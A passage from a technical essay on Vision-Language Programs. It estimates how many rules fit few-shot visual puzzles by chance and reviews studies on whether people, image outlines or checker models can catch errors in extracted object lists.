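This is more specific, but still not the intended rule. If the extractor writes `[standing, person, surfboard]` for someone standing next to a board, the program accepts one of the puzzle's negative examples. With InternVL3-8B, the program tested for `walking` or `holding` with `surfboard`, which is closer to carrying.

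The rule about red and gold objects that fitted 19 of 20 support images on CLEVR-Hans3 is harder to read. Wüst and colleagues summarize it as "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder". It accepts scenes that contain both a red object and a gold metal cylinder, or neither, and rejects scenes that contain only one. This is not a natural description of scenes with a small metal cube and a small metal sphere. Wüst and colleagues removed this coincidental match by deleting the two color words, but a search that tries enough combinations will often find others.

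### How many rules fit by chance

A rough calculation shows how often to expect such coincidences. For CLEVR-Hans3, the VLM proposes 10 objects and 10 properties, which gives 120 simple tests. Ten check for an object, 10 for a property, and 100 for an object with a property. Assume that each test is true of half the images, independently of the other tests and of the labels.

There are 120 · 119/2 = 7,140 pairs of tests. Each pair can be joined by `and` or `or`, and either test can have `not` in front of it, which makes eight rules per pair and 57,120 in total. A rule such as "red and cube" is true of a quarter of the images. To fit six positive and six negative images, it has to be true of all the positive ones and false of all the negative ones, which has the probability

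(1/4)⁶ · (3/4)⁶ = (3/16)⁶ ≈ 0.0000435.

For `or`, the two fractions swap, but the result is the same. So we expect 57,120 · 0.0000435 ≈ 2.5 rules to fit 12 images by chance. With 20 images, the exponent is 10 and the expected number falls to 0.003.

The same method works for other forms of rule:

| Form of rule, with negation allowed | Number of rules | Expected to fit 12 images | Expected to fit 20 images |
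|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 240 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| Two tests joined by `and` or `or` | 57,120 | 2.5 | 0.003 |
| Two tests joined by `xor` | 14,280 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| Three tests, joined by one `and` and one `or` | 13,480,320 | 2,200 | 6.7 |

The earlier estimate that about seven of the 30,450 programs would fit by chance on Bongard-HOI treated each program as a series of coin tosses. But `and` rules are rarely true and `or` rules are rarely false, and accounting for this reduces the estimate to 1.3.

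Rules with `xor` fit more often than rules with `and` or `or` because they are true of half the images, as the labels are. They are also more likely to nearly fit. The expected number of `xor` rules that get exactly 19 of 20 images right by chance is about 0.27, compared with 0.10 for `and` and `or` rules. Wüst and colleagues ran five models three times on three tasks, so it is not very surprising that one search found a rule about red objects and gold cylinders.

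The last row of the table may explain why the system overfitted when it had more time. The search tries programs with higher weights first, and these tend to be shorter, so more time lets it reach longer ones. If an extraction error makes the true rule fit only 19 of 20 images, any longer rule that fits all 20 by chance will replace it. Wüst and colleagues allow a program depth of 6 on COCOLogic and CLEVR-Hans3, which seems to leave room for three tests. They suggest choosing the time limit with separate validation images. This makes sense with plenty of images, but setting aside 4 of 12 would leave only 8 for the search, and about 71 of the two-test `and` and `or` rules would fit those 8 by chance.

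Several assumptions in this calculation are unrealistic, and they don't all err in the same direction:

- **Tests are rarely true of half the images.** Few scenes contain any particular combination, such as a red cube. If every test were true of only a tenth of the images, the 2.5 would fall to about 0.2.
- **Tests are not independent.** A scene with a red cube always contains a red object and a cube. Many rules are therefore near-duplicates, and chance fits tend to come in groups.
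- **The words are not random.** The VLM chooses them after looking at the task's images, and its instructions favor objects that appear in only some of them. Positive images may also have a setting in common that isn't part of the rule. Both make unintended fits more likely.
- **There are more than 120 tests.** The functions can also test for two properties, with or without a particular object, which adds 495 tests. On the same assumptions, 66 of the two-test rules would then fit 12 images by chance, and 0.08 would fit 20.

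The exact numbers therefore mean little. The drop from 12 images to 20 is more reliable, because each added pair of images, one positive and one negative, eliminates most of the remaining rules that fit only by chance.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

The calculation also shows that wrong labels can make rules that fit by chance fit better than the intended rule. If one of 12 support images is mislabeled, the intended rule fits only 11, while an average of 2.5 other rules fit all 12 by chance. If two are mislabeled, the intended rule fits only 10, while about 52 other rules fit 11 or 12.

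Some Bongard-OpenWorld tasks include images that don't match the intended rule. In "wooden floor living room", two positive images show a dining area and a staircase, so the intended rule can fit at most 10 of the 12 images, while a program that tests only for a wooden floor may fit all 12. In "tomato dishes", one negative support image clearly shows a tomato dish. The negative query image is a pizza with visible tomatoes, although one of the positive images is also a pizza. A system that found the intended rule would misclassify both negative images.

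Wrong query labels can also make a good rule fail or a bad one pass. For "statue buddha intricate carvings", the positive query image shows statues of Hindu deities. A program that tests for Buddha statues should reject the image and be marked wrong, whereas one that tests for any carved statue should accept it and be marked right. A correct answer on this query is therefore evidence against the intended rule. Wüst and colleagues rightly conclude that accuracy on such tasks is hard to interpret.

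### What evidence would single out the intended rule

More images help against coincidences, but they don't help if every image has the same gap. A thousand photographs of people with surfboards may never separate `holding` from `holding` with `surfboard`. The useful images are those on which the candidate rules disagree. If the extractor describes each scene as one would expect, three photographs are enough to separate the surfboard programs from the intended rule:

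| Photograph | `holding` | `holding` or `standing` with `surfboard` | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person carries a surfboard up the beach | yes | yes | yes |
| A person holds an umbrella | yes | no | no |
| A person stands beside a surfboard in the sand | no | yes | no |

The system could help find such images. At present it returns only the highest-ranked program, so a reader can't tell whether it was the only one that fit or one of fifty. It could instead keep all the programs that fit equally well, run them on unlabeled photographs, and have a person label the ones on which the programs' answers differ most. If each label ruled out half the remaining programs, six labels would reduce fifty programs to one.

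That program might still not be the intended rule, which may never have been among the fifty. The vocabulary may lack a word the rule needs, or an extraction error may have made the rule miss a support image. Keeping programs that miss one or two images would guard against extraction errors, but would also leave many more candidates to separate.

Labels on the answers also can't show what the extractor's words mean. To find that out, someone has to compare individual entries with their photographs, including photographs where the likely meanings would lead to different entries. For `holding`, these would include a person carrying a surfboard on their head without using their hands, and a person resting a hand on a board that is standing in the sand.

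## Whether people and tests can catch a bad list

Comparing entries with photographs helps only if people notice the mistakes. Wüst and colleagues noticed some in their own system, but there appears to be no controlled study of how other people use object and action lists. The closest evidence comes from experiments on concept lists and other visual explanations.

### How well people use explanations

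In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested 125 people recruited online. Most saw photographs of scenes and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. Their ticks determined a score for each of four scene types, and they then chose the type they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group got example images instead of concepts.

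| Explanation | Present concepts recognized | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25% in the last column. For the concept groups, this column scores the answer implied by the concepts they ticked. The researchers used only photographs where the true concepts led to the model's answer, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. All the errors in these groups therefore came from misjudging what was in the picture.

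Checking a list for omissions is much the same task. The vocabularies in Vision-Language Programs usually have 20 to 25 words, and at that length the participants overlooked roughly 40% of the concepts present. A short program has fewer words to check.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 950 people in total. The studies tested heatmaps, which highlight parts of an image, and prototypes, which match parts of an image to parts of earlier ones. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they judged 66–76% of correct predictions to be correct, but also 54–67% of wrong ones. In another task, they had to pick the correct prediction from four. With the best method on bird photographs, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the 25% expected from guessing.

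These results don't show that the explanations created the misplaced trust. The researchers had hidden the names of the predicted classes, so a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. Lists may be easier to check than heatmaps, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used but not what it detected there.

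An experiment with text did include the missing comparison. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. An action list that mentions a book contradicts an object list that omits it, so showing readers both lists might also reduce their reliance on incorrect answers.

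The most relevant evidence comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which reports two studies with 705 people in total. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the other sorted photographs of two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Some people saw the model's answer with six concepts, such as "striped chest", and some of these people could switch concepts on or off to see whether the answer changed.

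| What participants saw | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The concepts did not raise overall accuracy significantly above the answer alone in either study. There is weak evidence that they helped with the emails that the model got wrong. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer, but the group with editable concepts saw the same information and showed no significant improvement.

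The instructions asked people who could edit the concepts to fix any they disagreed with, even if they accepted the answer. They changed only 22% of the wrong concepts for emails and 33% for sparrows, along with 9% and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of these people never changed anything. If everyone saw a similar number of wrong concepts, the others changed about 34% of the wrong ones for emails and 51% for sparrows.

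The sparrow result is more troubling because the researchers had chosen photographs that clearly showed all the relevant parts of the bird, and there were only six concepts to check. Some people may have noticed mistakes and left them alone, since the bonuses rewarded correct classifications rather than corrections. The email figure is less reliable because it was often debatable whether an email concept was wrong. When two of the researchers labeled the concepts themselves, they agreed on 90% for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails.

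### Correcting an entry and watching the answer

If someone corrects an entry and the answer changes, they have learned that the answer depends on it. But even a true correction can make an answer worse, as it did for the dinner with candles. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study this harm. Write *R*(*S*) for a model's average loss after someone has corrected the set of concepts *S*, and *R*(∅) for its loss before any corrections. The harm is

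η(*S*) = *R*(*S*) − *R*(∅),

and a positive value means that the corrections made the model worse.

Correcting a concept prediction can provably do arbitrarily large harm, even if a model satisfies Espinosa Zarlenga's localization condition exactly and comes as close as one likes to satisfying sufficiency. The extra information in the model can be tuned to the concept predictions, including their mistakes, so correcting a prediction breaks the match. The proof relies on specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, and it doesn't settle what happens when both conditions hold exactly.

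To see how often corrections do harm, Verghese and colleagues trained models on bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term, correcting every concept lowered the average loss by 0.0019 compared with no corrections, as intended. But 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one harmful state on the way, and since few people would check all 50 concepts, they could stop at one.

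The harm was small, however. The largest rise in loss along the way averaged 0.0054, and a higher loss doesn't necessarily change an answer. To reduce it further, Verghese and colleagues penalized the model whenever correcting one more concept *i* raised the loss ℓ:

*L*mono = E[max(0, ℓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − ℓ(*S*))].

This lowered the average largest rise to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy.

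A program that reads a list has no hidden information for a correction to contradict, but a partial correction can still make its answer wrong. For example, under the COCOLogic rule "a dog or a car but not both", the correct answer for a photograph of a dog without a car is "yes". If the extractor reports a car and no dog, its two mistakes cancel and the program still answers "yes". Adding the dog without removing the car changes the answer to "no". With the 5% error rates assumed earlier, the extractor makes one mistake in 9.5% of photographs and two in 0.25%, so correcting a single entry would fix 38 answers for every one it broke. A reader can also anticipate this problem because the program contains `xor`.

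This check has two larger limits. The person has to know which entry is wrong, and Bogani and colleagues' participants were bad at this. Correcting a support image's list also has no effect until the search runs again, and the new search may return a different rule.

### Tying each entry to a place in the image

An entry is easier to check if the system also shows where it found the object. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Reasoning Tracer*, require a model to outline every object that it mentions in its reasoning. They compare each outline *m* with one approved by human annotators, *m**, by dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together:

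IoU(*m*, *m**) = |*m* ∩ *m**| / |*m* ∪ *m**|.

An object counts as found if this value is above a threshold such as 0.5. The benchmark has 304 questions. Two of the systems below use a separate model, SAM 2, to draw the outlines, while R-Sa2VA was trained for the task.

| System | Annotated objects found in the reasoning | Average overlap for those found | Overlap for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
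| Gemini 2.5 Pro with SAM 2 | 33.0% | 87.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SAM 2 | 14.7% | 91.7% | 51.7% |
| R-Sa2VA (4 billion parameters) | 66.3% | 87.3% | 59.5% |

The general-purpose models drew good outlines but left out most of the objects the annotators considered relevant. Contrary to the paper's text, its results show that these models scored above zero on reasoning. Training helped a lot, although R-Sa2VA still missed a third of the objects. The first measure also doesn't penalize extra objects, so a model that outlined everything in the picture would get a perfect score.

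Outlines would expose many invented objects in an object and action list, such as an `umbrella` entry whose outline surrounds a beach towel. They would also show which of two people is holding the surfboard, which the list alone can't show. But an omitted object has no outline, and the same outlines of a person and a board would fit `carrying`, `holding` and `standing` equally well. An outline also doesn't show that the answer depended on the object. When Yuan and colleagues trained their model further with rewards for correct answers, the answer score rose from 59.5% to 62.1%, while the share of objects found in the reasoning barely changed.

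### Asking another model to check

Another VLM can do the comparison that people find tedious. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the written reasoning of smaller VLMs. The judge first describes the image, then separates steps that report what is in the image from steps that draw conclusions, and checks whether each report is true of the image. They call the share of false reports the "unfaithful perception rate", although in the terms used here it measures accuracy.

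They also used a checker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to repair the reasoning as the model wrote it. When the checker flags a false report, the model rewrites that step, up to three times, and continues from the new version. These are the results for one model, ThinkLite-VL:

| Benchmark | False reports, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
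| MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |

The improvement in answers is good evidence that many of the repairs were real, because it doesn't depend on the judge. But not every model's answers improved. Another model, OpenVLThinker, went from 11.8% false reports to 2.3% on MMVP, while its correct answers fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. Of 5,532 flagged steps, 3,315 passed within three attempts and 2,217 never did, so the paper's figure of over 90% corrected can't be right. A rewritten step may also pass because it has become vaguer, just as deleting a doubtful entry makes a list more accurate but less complete.

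To check the judge, two authors labeled 300 pieces of reasoning by hand. The judge's count of false reports in each piece, which averaged only 0.6, had a correlation of 0.69 with theirs. The comparison did not check which reports were false, so a judge could agree on the count while flagging the wrong sentence.

Scores from this kind of check can help people who can't see the image, such as blind users. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o turned a VLM's explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and answered them. The share of "yes" answers measures how well the explanation fits the image. A second score measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. When people were shown the product of the two scores, their accuracy at judging whether the VLM was right rose by 11.1 percentage points, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points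 less often.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, check objects with two specialized models instead. One estimates the probability *c*p that an object is in the image, and the other tries to locate it, with confidence *c*g. The combined score is

*c* = 0.7*c*p + 0.3*c*g,

and anything above 0.6 counts as definitely present. If *c*p is 0.9, the total is at least 0.63, so the object passes even if the second model can't find it anywhere. The check is also about existence, so it could pass the paper's own example of a bicycle wrongly described as yellow. Using the score to guide the reasoning raised one model's average from 48.2% to 58.9%, but the same score did the grading, so some improvement was to be expected.

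All these checks examine what a model has written, so they can't find omissions. To find those, the checker would have to go through the vocabulary and ask about each word missing from the list, which would mean doing the extraction a second time.

### Keeping doubt in the list

A list could also help readers spot doubtful entries by including the extractor's confidence in each one. A probabilistic visual program combines these probabilities, as Mao and colleagues' system did on CLEVR. If `birthday cake` has a probability of 0.6 and `candles` 0.9, an ordinary program treats both as present and answers "yes". A probabilistic one multiplies them and gets 0.54, so a reader can see that "yes" is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Multiplying assumes that the two are independent, which cakes and candles are not, but given these two probabilities, the probability that both are present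 must be between 0.5 and 0.6.

The system could then pass doubtful photographs to a person. A decision rule built for probabilities can work well, as Camposampiero and colleagues' rule learner did. But this approach misses confident mistakes. A VLM biased toward four-legged pumas may give "four legs" just as high a probability when the puma has five. Probabilities can also bring back the leakage of the candle example if the search can choose the cutoffs.

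Reasoning shortcuts need a different warning, because an extractor can be completely confident in a wrong meaning. Marconato and other researchers developed bears, a method that trains an ensemble of extractors, typically 5 to 10, to give correct answers while disagreeing about the concepts wherever the answers allow it. In the driving example, one member might have the right meanings and another might have swapped pedestrians and red lights. When a pedestrian crosses, both output "stop", but the first labels the pedestrian correctly and the second labels it `red_light`. The ensemble is certain of the answer but evenly split on the concept, which is a sign not to trust the word `red_light`.

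The disagreement doesn't show which member is right, and members that all make the same mistake won't disagree. The method has no direct equivalent in Vision-Language Programs, where nobody trains the extractor on the answers. The nearest substitute would be to compare lists from several VLMs, but these can also share a mistake, as when three leading models misread the earlier photograph of the aircraft crew in the same way.

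### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the extractor's errors it will catch. Suppose an extractor and a checker each misjudge 5% of entries. The table compares a case in which their mistakes are independent with one in which the checker repeats 60% of the extractor's mistakes.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's accuracy | 95% | 95% |
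| Entries on which the two agree | 90.5% | 96% |
| False entries that pass the check | 0.25% | 3% |

When the two models make the same mistakes, 12 times as many errors go undetected, yet the models agree more often, so high agreement can be a sign of shared mistakes.

This problem may have affected Uppaal and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the checker, matched the labels of Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, with an F1 score of 97.8% for false reports (F1 combines the share of false reports it found with the share of its flags that were right). The judge agreed with people much less closely, at 0.69. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the fall in false reports partly reflects two related models agreeing with each other. On MMVP, false reports fell from 8.4% to 1.7% when Claude checked ThinkLite-VL's reasoning, but only to 6.5% when ThinkLite-VL checked its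 own. However, a small model is a weak checker of anything, so this doesn't prove that shared mistakes were the cause.

The results of He and colleagues are also ambiguous. They used GPT-4o to score how well models' explanations fit the image. Averaged over three benchmarks, explanations for correct answers scored 0.20 higher than those for wrong answers when GPT-4o checked LLaVA, 0.07 higher when it checked itself, and 0.05 higher when it checked Qwen2.5-VL, a different company's model. The small gap for GPT-4o could mean that it misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, but the gap for Qwen2.5-VL was even smaller, so the mistakes of better models may simply be harder to catch.

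Independent labels from people would measure the problem directly. At the speed of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants with 16 concepts, one person would take five and a half minutes to label 12 support images. Labeling all 166 Bongard-HOI tasks would take about 15 hours and cost around $180 at the $12 an hour the study paid. Quality is a bigger obstacle than money, since those participants missed 39% of the concepts present. If three people missed concepts independently, all three would miss only about 6% of them, but they would probably tend to miss the same small or half-hidden objects. Each new vocabulary would also need new labels.

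Even established labels can be wrong. In one version of the bird dataset CUB, every bird of a species gets the same concept labels, so a bird photographed from behind can be labeled "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible. Because of this, Bogani and colleagues had to check their sparrow images by hand.

### A study that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would test whether people who see the lists are better at predicting when a system will fail. It needs images for which the extraction errors are known. These errors can be identified exactly in rendered scenes such as CLEVR's, and for photographs several people could label the relevant words without seeing the system's lists. The test should include cases where a false list leads to a right answer and cases where a true list leads to a wrong one, so that people can't succeed just by assuming that every bad entry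 means a wrong answer.

One group would see the photograph and the system's answer, a second would also see the list, and a third would see the list and the program. A fourth would see an accurate list that a person wrote and the system did not use to produce its answer. If the fourth group trusted wrong answers more than the first did, the mere presence of a list would be increasing trust.

The task must be hard enough for the list to matter. Anyone can see whether a person is carrying a surfboard, so readers could ignore the list and judge the answer from the photograph. Using photographs of unfamiliar birds would avoid this problem. Another solution would be to have readers study a program and its support images, then predict which new photographs the system will get wrong before they see its answers. This prediction task would test whether reading a rule such as `holding` makes people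 expect the system to fail on someone holding an umbrella.

Researchers should report how many wrong answers readers catch and how many right ones they reject, because a reader who distrusts everything catches every error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in wrong answers caught, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 16 · 0.55 · 0.45 / 0.10² ≈ 400

judgments of wrong answers. With two wrong answers per person, as in Bogani and colleagues' studies, that means 200 people in each group, and somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If the group with lists caught more errors without rejecting more correct answers, lists would have passed the test that matters most for inspection. If only the developers could do it, lists would still be useful for debugging, but publishing them would give other people little protection.
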